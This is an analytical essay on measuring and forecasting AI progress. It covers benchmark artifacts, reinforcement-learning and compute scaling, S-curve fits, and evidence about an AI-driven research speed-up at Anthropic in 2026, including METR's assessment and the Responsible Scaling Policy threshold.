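The most direct check is to score the same models on the old and new versions of a test. METR did this for 14 models, and its separate trials of the software showed that the new tasks were not the only reason for GPT-4o's lower score. Combining old scores for old models with new scores for new ones may create an artificial bend in the trend where the two sets meet. In METR's long-run series, GPT-3.5 still has its TH1 score while GPT-4 has its TH1.1 score. This lowers the measured growth between them by 0.6 doublings and raises the measured growth after GPT-4 by the same amount.

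Plotting success on a fixed kind of task also helps. Nguyen and Fithian plot each AI's estimated chance of completing tasks that take a person 15 seconds, 1 minute, 4 minutes and so on up to 16 hours. Where the lines for two lengths are close together, the AIs are about equally likely to complete both, so a jump in horizon from one length to the other means little. In their data, an AI with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon have only slightly different estimated chances of success at every task length.

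Developers who are behind the leaders offer another test. If a bend comes from the scale, their progress should also speed up when their models reach the same score, even if that happens a year later. But a new training method would also reach them late, so the delay alone does little to show which caused the bend. Developers can also apply a new method to small models that still score below the suspect part of the scale. If those models also improve faster than their predecessors did, the scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

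Analysts can also simulate the measuring process. They create artificial models whose ability rises at a constant rate and use the estimated difficulty of the real tasks to decide which ones each model solves. They then calculate scores and test for a break exactly as they do for real models. If the bend in the real record is larger than those in nearly all the simulated records, the mix of tasks probably did not produce it alone. The simulation requires an assumption about how ability translates into success, so analysts should repeat it with several success curves.

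## Causes that run out and causes that continue

The cause of a jump in AI scores is a better guide to how long it will last than any curve fitted to the scores. Two developers could post identical scores for two years, one because its researchers keep finding better training methods and the other because it is moving idle chips onto model training. No test on the scores can distinguish these causes, but the second developer will slow down once all its chips are in use, and a forecaster who knows how many are still idle can estimate when.

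### Growth in compute and in algorithms

The usual way to separate the causes starts from effective compute, which Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* defines as compute adjusted for algorithmic progress. If $C$ is training compute, $A$ is the efficiency of the algorithms, and each doubling of effective compute adds $k$ points of capability, then

$$y = k\log_2(C \cdot A), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = k\,(c + a),$$

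where $c$ and $a$ are the doublings per year of compute and of efficiency. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* puts the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year, so $c = 2$. The sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability gives $a \approx 2.6$. Together they make 4.6 doublings a year.

A one-off quadrupling of compute is a level shift and adds about five months of progress. If compute instead starts growing eightfold a year, progress is 22% faster for as long as budgets can support that growth.

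Feedback is different because capability itself raises $a$ or $c$. Suppose every ten doublings of effective compute add half of the original rate to algorithmic progress. If $x$ is the number of doublings gained so far, growth becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 2 + 2.6\,(1 + 0.05x) = 4.6 + 0.13x.$$

The growth rate then doubles every 5.4 years. After one year, though, the developer is only 0.3 doublings ahead of where it would have been without feedback, which is too little to detect. METR's estimate that AI may have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, reported by Newsroom America, would imply a much stronger effect. Feedback can also die out if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI speeds up the search.

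### Why reinforcement learning might have given a temporary boost

Part of an input can grow much faster than the whole for a while if it starts small. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, then improve it with reinforcement learning (RL). The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in an October 2025 post, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, that RL raised the total training cost of the first reasoning models to something like 1.01 times the cost of pretraining alone. Multiplying the RL cost by ten would raise the total to 1.10, an increase of 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

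Epoch AI had made a similar argument earlier in 2025. OpenAI's o3 came out four months after o1 and used ten times as much compute, a figure that almost certainly refers to RL compute. That growth has to slow once RL compute reaches the size of the whole training budget, because it can then grow only as fast as the budget.

An example with assumed numbers shows how soon this could happen. RL starts at 1% of the budget and grows tenfold every 5 months, while the budget grows fourfold a year. They are equal after $t$ months, when

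$$0.01 \times 10^{t/5} = 4^{t/12}, \qquad t = \frac{2}{\tfrac{1}{5} - \tfrac{\log_{10} 4}{12}} \approx 13.$$

In practice RL would have to slow a little earlier, since pretraining needs some of the money. The starting share has little effect on the date, and starting at 0.1% delays it only to month 20. The growth rate matters more. If RL grows tenfold every 10 months, it takes 40 months to fill the budget.

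RL compute grows about 250-fold a year until month 13 and fourfold a year afterwards. If every tenfold increase adds the same number of points, RL's yearly contribution to capability falls by three-quarters. Models keep their earlier gains, so capability would return to its old growth rate but stay above the old trend line. This would be a level shift spread over about a year, and it would look like an acceleration while it was under way.

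Ord also argues that RL gives poor returns. In a chart OpenAI published with o1, 100 times more RL raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 33% to 66%. Letting the model use 100 times more compute while answering raised it from about 20% to 80%. At these rates, RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from 100 times more compute while answering. Ord expected that one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 might bring another jump, but that cheap growth from RL would then be over.

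### How much of training is now reinforcement learning

Few developers publish their RL compute as a share of pretraining compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of 3.75% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about 20% for the related model R1. Even a fivefold error in the share would move the date in the example by less than five months.

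Some developers have already reached parity between RL and pretraining compute. According to Ord, a chart shown at the launch of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that RL had used about as much compute as pretraining. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, scaled up RL 20-fold for its model Composer 1.5. Digital Applied, a web agency, reports that the model's post-training used more compute than the pretraining of its base model.

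Other developers still have room to increase RL. Xiaomi's report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) puts the cost of RL for its larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, at $2.6 million. It doesn't give a pretraining cost, but we can estimate one roughly. The model was trained on 30 trillion tokens (word fragments) and uses 42 billion parameters for each. At six operations per parameter per token, pretraining took about $7.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Epoch AI estimated that pretraining DeepSeek-V3 cost around $6 million for $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. At the same price, Xiaomi's pretraining would have cost about $15 million. RL would then be about 17% of the cost of pretraining, or more if computing has become cheaper since. Xiaomi could increase RL about sixfold before it cost as much as pretraining.

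The industry therefore did not run out of easy growth in RL on a single date. The leading American companies, whose models set most of the records, have published too little to establish when they reached that point.

### Returns to further scaling

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how scores rise with RL compute. They describe the pass rate $P$ on held-out problems by an S-curve,

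$$P(R) = P_0 + \frac{P_{\max} - P_0}{1 + (R_{\text{mid}}/R)^B},$$

where $R$ is RL compute, $P_0$ the pass rate at the start, $P_{\max}$ the ceiling, $R_{\text{mid}}$ the compute at which half of the possible gain has arrived, and $B$ the steepness. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely predicted its results up to 100,000.

RL on a given model levels off, but the equation describing this holds for a fixed model and fixed training data, and the ceiling also depends on the training recipe. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A better recipe counts as algorithmic progress in the growth equation, and the budget arithmetic sets no limit on it.

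Better pretraining can also increase the gains from RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on chess games and then used RL on chess puzzles. Models with longer pretraining performed better at the start of RL and gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The same pattern appeared in a model trained on mathematics. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, also reports that better pretraining improved results after RL. A developer that returns to larger pretraining runs can therefore make its RL more productive as well.

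The chess experiments also suggest that a rising RL share is not in itself a sign of exhaustion. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute to use for RL rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds to Ord's estimate of returns. The slopes in that estimate come from a handful of points on a chart, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from its compute axes. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a newer RL method had more than twice the slope of an older one, though at much smaller scale. The cost of long reasoning also falls quickly. On FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December, at roughly a third of the cost.

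A lab may run out of useful training problems before it runs out of money. During RL, Cursor's model began to solve most of its training problems, so it had little left to learn from them. Cursor responded with harder tasks, and *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version. Xiaomi's returns from RL had not run out by October 2026. MiMo-V2.6-Pro rose from 58.4% to 72.6% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE over the course of RL, and *MiMo-V2.6* describes the rise as steady.

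### Whether the slowdown came

Epoch AI thought that RL compute would probably catch up with the overall frontier by 2026 and that progress might slow after that. Instead, progress sped up again in late 2025, according to both ECI and METR's measurements.

The timing within 2025 also fits the argument poorly. RL compute grew tenfold between o1 and o3, when it was supposedly at its cheapest. If it had been driving ECI, 2025 should have been one of the index's fastest periods, but for most of the year ECI grew at close to its rate before the 2024 break. Time horizons fit the argument better, since they kept doubling about every four months.

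The argument didn't account for other inputs speeding up while RL slowed down. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. OpenAI then fixed its pretraining problems and could scale pretraining up again. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* had predicted such a return to larger runs and suggested that market pressure had delayed it. This means OpenAI had not been using its whole compute budget for the final training run and had some in reserve when RL began to need much more. Cursor also says it is now training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute.

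The arithmetic still holds for RL itself, since a developer that already uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining can't keep multiplying RL compute by ten every few months. But it failed as a forecast of overall progress, and someone who used it in 2025 to dismiss the acceleration would have been badly wrong by late 2026. It may still prove right about a later slowdown if the larger pretraining runs, which budgets limit, are also a one-time catch-up.

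### One S-curve for base models and another for reasoning

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, turned a similar idea into a model with dates. Their paper appeared in February 2026 and used METR's original results for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). They first fitted a single S-curve to the time horizon $h$ by release date $d$:

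$$h = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The inflection point, where growth in minutes per month is fastest, came out at 6 June 2025, already in the past.

They then split capability into a base part and a reasoning part, which multiply each other:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big).$$

Both $b$ and $r$ are S-curves, and $r$ applies only to reasoning models. The estimated inflection dates were 21 November 2024 for $b$, the base-model curve, and 6 June 2026 for $r$, the reasoning curve. This model gives about the same horizons as METR's exponential until early July 2026, then levels off unless a new breakthrough arrives. Ge and colleagues presented it to show that the same data also supported a plateau, not as a firm forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible.

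The single S-curve failed almost immediately. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which this one placed in June 2025. The longest horizon then was roughly 100 minutes, so the ceiling had to be a little over 3 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded that five days after the release of the last model in the data, though its error bars included 3 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 7 to 12 hours, depending on which tasks are counted.

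The two-part model did only slightly better. METR's seven-month trend, continued from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, reaches about 6 hours in early July 2026. In the model, reasoning has made half of its total contribution by then, so the horizon could only about double again, to around 12 hours, unless base models still had much room to improve. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached around 12 hours by March. Since June, when the slowdown in reasoning should have begun, the ECI record has risen by about 11 points, and the November update by Kinniment and colleagues still found exponential growth in some capabilities.

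Measuring the single curve's errors in minutes made a plateau look better supported than it was. The curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, so its typical error was about 5 minutes and the exponential's was about 18. Five minutes is 4% of GPT-5's horizon but nearly all of GPT-4's, so a fit in minutes depends almost entirely on the last few models. METR instead fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives every doubling equal weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

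### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

Let $L$ be the ceiling of an S-curve and $r$ its early growth rate. Well below the ceiling the curve is almost equal to the exponential $Le^{rt}$, and the ratio between them is

$$\frac{h(t)}{Le^{rt}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{rt}} = 1 - \frac{h(t)}{L}.$$

The percentage by which an S-curve falls below the exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling, the gap is 10%, or 0.15 doublings, which is far too small to see in measurements that scatter by half a doubling. The gap grows to half a doubling only at 29% of the ceiling, when fewer than two doublings remain before the ceiling.

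Until then the data provide very little information about where the ceiling is. At a horizon of 10 hours, the gap is 10% if the ceiling is 100 hours and 1% if it is 1,000 hours. Shen and colleagues had the same difficulty with RL on chess puzzles. Most of their runs ended before the curve had flattened, so they gave up estimating a ceiling and fitted a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The successful prediction by Khatri and colleagues covered only one further doubling of compute and kept the model, data and method unchanged, whereas all three change over three years of frontier models.

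### Many S-curves, one trend

If every method levels off, a steady trend requires new methods to keep arriving. Suppose a new one starts every 12 months and eventually doubles the time horizon three times. The time horizon then doubles three times a year on average, and how smooth the growth looks depends on how long each method takes to mature.

If each method takes 13 months to go from 10% to 90% of its gain, its gain is still growing when the next method takes over. The combined growth rate then stays within about 14% of its average, which gives a nearly straight line on a log scale. If each method matures in half that time, the growth rate swings between 0.3 and 2 times its average. An observer would then report an acceleration and a slowdown every year, even though the underlying process had not changed. ECI's jump in late 2024, slower growth for most of 2025 and later speed-up could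 be such a pattern.

Ge and colleagues prove a related result for a fixed set of technologies whose effects multiply. If all $k$ technologies grow from the start, capability first grows like $e^{kx}$, where $x$ is time. The growth rate drops by about one unit each time a technology passes its inflection point, and growth stops when the last one levels off. The growth rate can never rise in this simplified version. An acceleration like that of 2024 requires a technology that becomes important later, as reasoning does in their fitted model.

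A lasting acceleration would require new methods to arrive more often than before, or each to bring a larger gain. Reasoning models are only one such method, so they provide almost no evidence of how often new ones arrive. Forecasters have to estimate that rate from current research and from how often earlier methods appeared, which is why Ge and colleagues leave the question of the next breakthrough to people who know the field.

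## The 2026 speed-up at Anthropic, judged as it happened

Claude Mythos Preview gave forecasters reason to suspect a new break in the trend. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, but did not release it to the public. It did publish a chart of its models' scores on AECI, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay from that spring, the chart puts Opus 4.6 at about 153 and Mythos Preview at about 161. Anthropic's earlier models had gained 15.7 points a year, so a gain of about 8 points was about six months of progress in two.

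The jump looked smaller on Epoch's public scale. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd noted that outsiders who converted the score to that scale found Mythos Preview close to trend. Todd guessed that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own. But a reader replied that both charts use the same AECI data. If so, the charts may disagree mostly because they compare Mythos Preview with different trends. Anthropic's models had lagged behind the leaders, so Mythos Preview could be far above the company's own trend and still be on the industry's.

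Anthropic fitted one line to its scores before a breakpoint and another to those after it, and published results for two breakpoints. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28, but the 67.4 figure depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

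The release date matters nearly as much. Eight points in two months is three times the old rate. Todd pointed out that if a full release took another month, the gap would be three months and the rate only twice the old one.

### Guesses at a time horizon

Todd used the past correlation between AECI and METR's measurements to guess a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gets 87 hours. It multiplies the two months by 4.28 to get 8.6 months of progress, which is 2.86 doublings at one every three months. Starting from 12 hours, that gives $12 \times 2^{2.86} \approx 87$. The eight points on the chart equal only 6.1 months of progress, which gives 49 hours by the same method, so most of the gap between the two guesses comes from multiplying by 4.28.

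METR's estimate was at least 16 hours, with a wide interval. The longest task in its suite takes a person 30 hours, so METR could not have used the suite to confirm either guess. It also could not rule out that the model was on trend, because at one doubling every 3.6 months, horizons would have grown from 12 hours to about 18 between the two releases.

### Four explanations

Todd considered four explanations for the jump. Two of them were that it might be chance, or that Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging on ECI. In either case, a single data point should barely change the estimated trend.

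Anthropic might also have trained an unusually large model. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times as large. A scale-up like that brings forward gains that would have come later, and Anthropic could not repeat it every few months. However, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that training took around $10^{27}$ operations, which *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes as roughly on the industry's long-run trend. Anthropic credited human research. It had interviewed the people involved and was confident that AI had not helped much with the advances, but it kept the details secret.

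The third possibility was that models were learning general skills such as planning and correcting their own errors. A model that can use these skills on tasks lasting several weeks might also manage tasks lasting several months, so time horizons would grow ever faster. One reader objected that a junior programmer who handles multi-week tasks well is still far from being able to run a project that lasts years.

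Finally, AI might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that progress tripled. Todd thought this unlikely. In an informal poll, Anthropic's staff had put their productivity with Mythos Preview at about four times what it would be without AI, but Greenblatt put the true gain in labour productivity at around 1.6 times. Because research also needs computing power, Todd estimated that a gain of that size would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Also, the researchers who built Mythos Preview had mostly worked with earlier, weaker models.

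Todd thought the likeliest explanations for the speed-up were chance or catching up, along with the large training run. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also concludes that the model was probably an outlier.

### Todd's indicators

Todd also named five things to watch over the next three months: the 80% time horizon of Mythos Preview, the ECI scores of the next one or two big releases, Anthropic's revenue, better estimates of how much AI helps researchers, and the price of computing. Revenue and computing prices mainly track demand, which can rise sharply without a change in the pace of research.

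The time horizon was less decisive than Todd had hoped. An 80% horizon of 6 hours would have meant six months of progress in two months, and 6 hours is short enough for METR's task suite to measure. But METR derives the 80% and 50% horizons from the same fitted curve, and the suite had few tasks hard enough to show where that curve falls for Mythos Preview.

The next releases at first supported Todd's view. Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement, and its AECI score was back on the old trend. In June, Claude Fable 5 set an ECI record almost exactly on the earlier trend line for reasoning models. At the end of Todd's three months, a forecaster could reasonably have called Mythos Preview a one-off.

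By November that was much harder to maintain. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) gives an AECI score of 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2. The table shows the scores that would have been predicted for its release date under several assumptions, using the scores from April.

| Assumption in April 2026 | Predicted AECI on 9 November |
|---|---|
| Return to the old trend | 165 |
| The jump lasts, but growth stays at 15.7 points a year | 170 |
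| Growth of 28.8 points a year from Mythos Preview | 178 |
| Growth of 67.4 points a year from Mythos Preview | 201 |

The actual score was within two points of the third forecast. That forecast used the growth rate from the fit that had the earlier breakpoint and more models. The two lowest forecasts missed by 14 and 9 points. But the April scores were read from a chart, and Anthropic may have recalculated the index since then, so a difference of a point or two means little.

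Estimates of how much AI helps researchers became more numerous but did not converge. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants' median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and 3 times as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) inferred from the same figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that the quality of the code had not changed, but others at METR disagreed.

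METR (2026) had already criticized a similar survey in a May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

### METR's assessment in November

METR then placed a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. METR did not test the unreleased models itself, but it learned when each model became available to most employees, as Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly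 Redacted* (2026). This helps with the dating problem, because a model can be in use inside the company long before its public release.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of around 1.3 or 3 times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the baseline as the twelve months before October 2025, but METR's baseline covers 19 months.

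Most of the published evidence is AECI, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

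METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the extra speed, perhaps 80%. METR called this a guess, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

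The public cannot check most of the evidence behind these judgements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a note that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, which would be the most direct evidence of what caused the speed-up. The redacted evidence may not be decisive, since METR writes that much of it has several plausible interpretations.

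### A jump, a new slope, or a late arrival

Mowshowitz acknowledges that a forecaster looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump with no change in the growth rate, but he thinks METR's data on unreleased models rule this out. Those data also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

But the unreleased models provide less new information than you would expect from their number. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed that two share dates with public models and took these to be versions of the same pretrained models. dprkay also redrew METR's chart without the smaller Sonnet models. A jump at Mythos Preview, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, fitted the remaining data well, so part of the apparent doubling may be a level shift.

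Another objection accepts the new slope but disputes its cause. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that the industry's 2024 speed-up was really a speed-up at OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no break until late 2025, and that break is visible in ordinary ECI scores as well as in AECI. Each company has therefore sped up once, by a factor of about two. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up, and Anthropic's could be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

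This explanation fits METR's finding that the speed-up fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times when models from all developers were included. METR suggests the gap may also exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

The explanation has weaknesses too. Anthropic released a model that could reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the delay would have to be in scaling up the training. It is also partly consistent with METR's findings, since METR thinks that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. The disagreement is about why the fast pace has continued. If AI assistance is the reason, OpenAI should now speed up a second time, because its researchers also have strong coding agents. GPT-6.2 Astra's place beside Fable 5.2 at the top of ECI in November could be early evidence of this, but only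 if OpenAI's next models also stay above the old line. The December 2025 break in *TasteVal* is little help, because it shows that AI models became better at choosing experiments but not why.

Pretraining loss would help to separate the causes because it leaves out reinforcement learning. It measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve alongside its AECI trend on 4 December. A reader of Lifland's post took the curve to confirm that Mythos Preview and its successor Mythos 5 came from the same pretraining run. If so, any gain between the two models came from later training, as nostalgebraist's argument would suggest. But AI may have helped with the later training too.

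### The threshold in Anthropic's policy

The size and cause of the speed-up determine whether it meets a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments about managing the risks of more capable models. The threshold is dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. According to Cotra, the July 2026 version requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating research, rather than to more compute or other inputs.

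Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a value of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

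In early November Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.)

Whether Anthropic has reached the threshold depends largely on how strictly one reads the policy. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from METR's figures that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which is the result if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a log scale ($2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$). If AI had to double the pace by itself, Anthropic would still be short of the threshold. If the overall pace has to double and AI is plausibly the main reason, METR's central estimate is right at the threshold. Either conclusion could be wrong, because the range of 1.3 to 3 extends well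 below and above two.

### From doubled progress to research labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from training compute and better algorithms, and faster research speeds up only the algorithms. At the growth rates used earlier (2 doublings a year from compute and 2.6 from algorithms), doubling the total without faster compute growth requires 7.2 doublings a year from algorithms, or 2.8 times the old rate. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

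Algorithmic progress in turn depends on labour $L$ and on the compute available for experiments $E$. Cotra assumes that they matter equally:

$$\text{rate of algorithmic progress} \propto L^{1/2}E^{1/2}.$$

If only labour increases, it has to grow by the square of the desired speed-up, which gives 4 to 9 times.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each new improvement takes more work than the last. Anthropic must keep increasing its research labour to hold the new pace, and Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about 10 times. This means that each researcher does ten days of work in one. Having ten times as many researchers would not be equivalent, because they would get in each other's way.

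The result depends heavily on the size of the speed-up. The next table repeats the calculation for other values in METR's range, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

| Overall progress due to AI | Algorithmic progress | Research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.2 times | 5.0 times |
| 2 times | 2.8 times | 7.7 times |
| 3 times | 4.5 times | 21 times |

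The assumption that labour and compute matter equally is just as important. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times the fourfold gain that its staff reported. That implies an exponent for labour of about 0.28 in Cotra's formula, instead of 0.5. Even a twelvefold gain in labour would then speed up overall progress by only about 1.6 times.

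In October, Anthropic's staff reported an average twelvefold speed-up in informal polls answered with emoji reactions. Cotra notes that this agrees well with the estimate of 10, but acknowledges that the true figure could plausibly be much higher or lower. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that even a fourfold gain is a demanding claim when taken literally. It would mean that Anthropic would do as well if its staff had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Staff answering a quick poll may have had only coding in mind.

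The calculation also can't show that AI caused the speed-up, because that is its starting assumption. If nostalgebraist is right, progress could have doubled with a much smaller gain in research labour.

### Faster progress and self-sustaining progress

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees strong evidence in the assessment that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than readers expected. Davidson sees moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until AI is far more capable than people, which is known as an intelligence explosion.

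Progress could slow down even if AI did all the research. Suppose an improvement in algorithms doubles the amount of research AI can do. If the next improvement of the same size requires 1.5 times as much work, it arrives in three-quarters of the time, and the one after that comes sooner still. If it requires 2.5 times as much work, it takes 25% longer to arrive, and progress slows down.

Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages and asks what METR's findings imply for each:

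- **More capable AI provides more research labour.** A moderate rise in ECI seems to have brought a large increase in labour, so Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than before.
- **More labour produces more research, even if compute does not keep up.** Some economists expect a shortage of compute to cancel most of the gain. Progress has doubled without faster growth in compute, which counts against the strictest version of that view, but the shortage could still take effect later.
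- **More research produces more capable AI.** Some of the recent progress came from methods such as reinforcement learning that made improvement easier. Davidson raises this estimate only a little.

The first two revisions assume that METR is right about AI's share of the speed-up. Davidson argues that readers who doubt this should put more weight on the third stage, because something must have made progress faster. But the faster progress might not last if it came from a method that Anthropic adopted late and can scale up only once.

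Much of the disagreement about an explosion is therefore about when compute will become a bottleneck. The benefits of some algorithms might be visible only in larger training runs, in which case extra research labour could not replace the missing chips. Davidson counts METR's statement that it saw no foreseeable bottlenecks as evidence against this. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell how far ahead METR could look.

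## Jumps in compute spending, revenue and adoption

How soon a compute shortage would slow AI research depends on how fast companies can buy more compute. Outsiders can track these purchases much better than they can track research inside Anthropic. Someone has to pay for every increase, so a forecaster can ask where the money will come from. Revenue and adoption can fall, unlike a record score, so a temporary surge in either is easier to recognise.

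### The 3.4-month doubling time

According to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It grew 300,000-fold in about five years. If it had doubled every two years, the pace of Moore's law, it would have grown sevenfold. OpenAI expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that this would happen soon. The chips for the largest runs cost less than $10 million, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware.

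Two months later, Carey (2018) pointed out in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable. If the chips for one run cost $5 million and that cost grew tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion in a little over five years.

The trend broke well before that. If it had continued from AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system of October 2017, the largest training run in mid-2020 would have used about 600 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites a calculation by Alex Lyzhov that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much.

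Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123 systems, while OpenAI had used about 15. Most of the 123 followed a trend in which compute had doubled every 5.7 months since 2010. In late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo, a separate group of very large projects appeared that used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the rest. A single line through both groups is too steep because the very large projects are all at the recent end. For roughly the period OpenAI had studied, a single line gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure. Without the very large projects, the doubling time was 4.5 months.

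A rough calculation supports this explanation. A 300,000-fold increase is 18.2 doublings. Growth at one doubling every 5.7 months would produce 10.9 of them in five years and two months. The other 7.3 doublings amount to a one-time increase of about 160-fold, which is within the gap Sevilla and colleagues found between the groups. OpenAI's trend was therefore probably a level shift on top of slower growth. A few companies had decided to spend far more on flagship projects, and anyone who extended the trend was assuming they would keep raising their spending that sharply.

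The division into two groups is uncertain because the researchers first made it by eye and had only 16 very large models. Including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero also lengthens the estimated doubling time for compute among record-setting models from 2016 to 2022, from 7.5 months to about a year.

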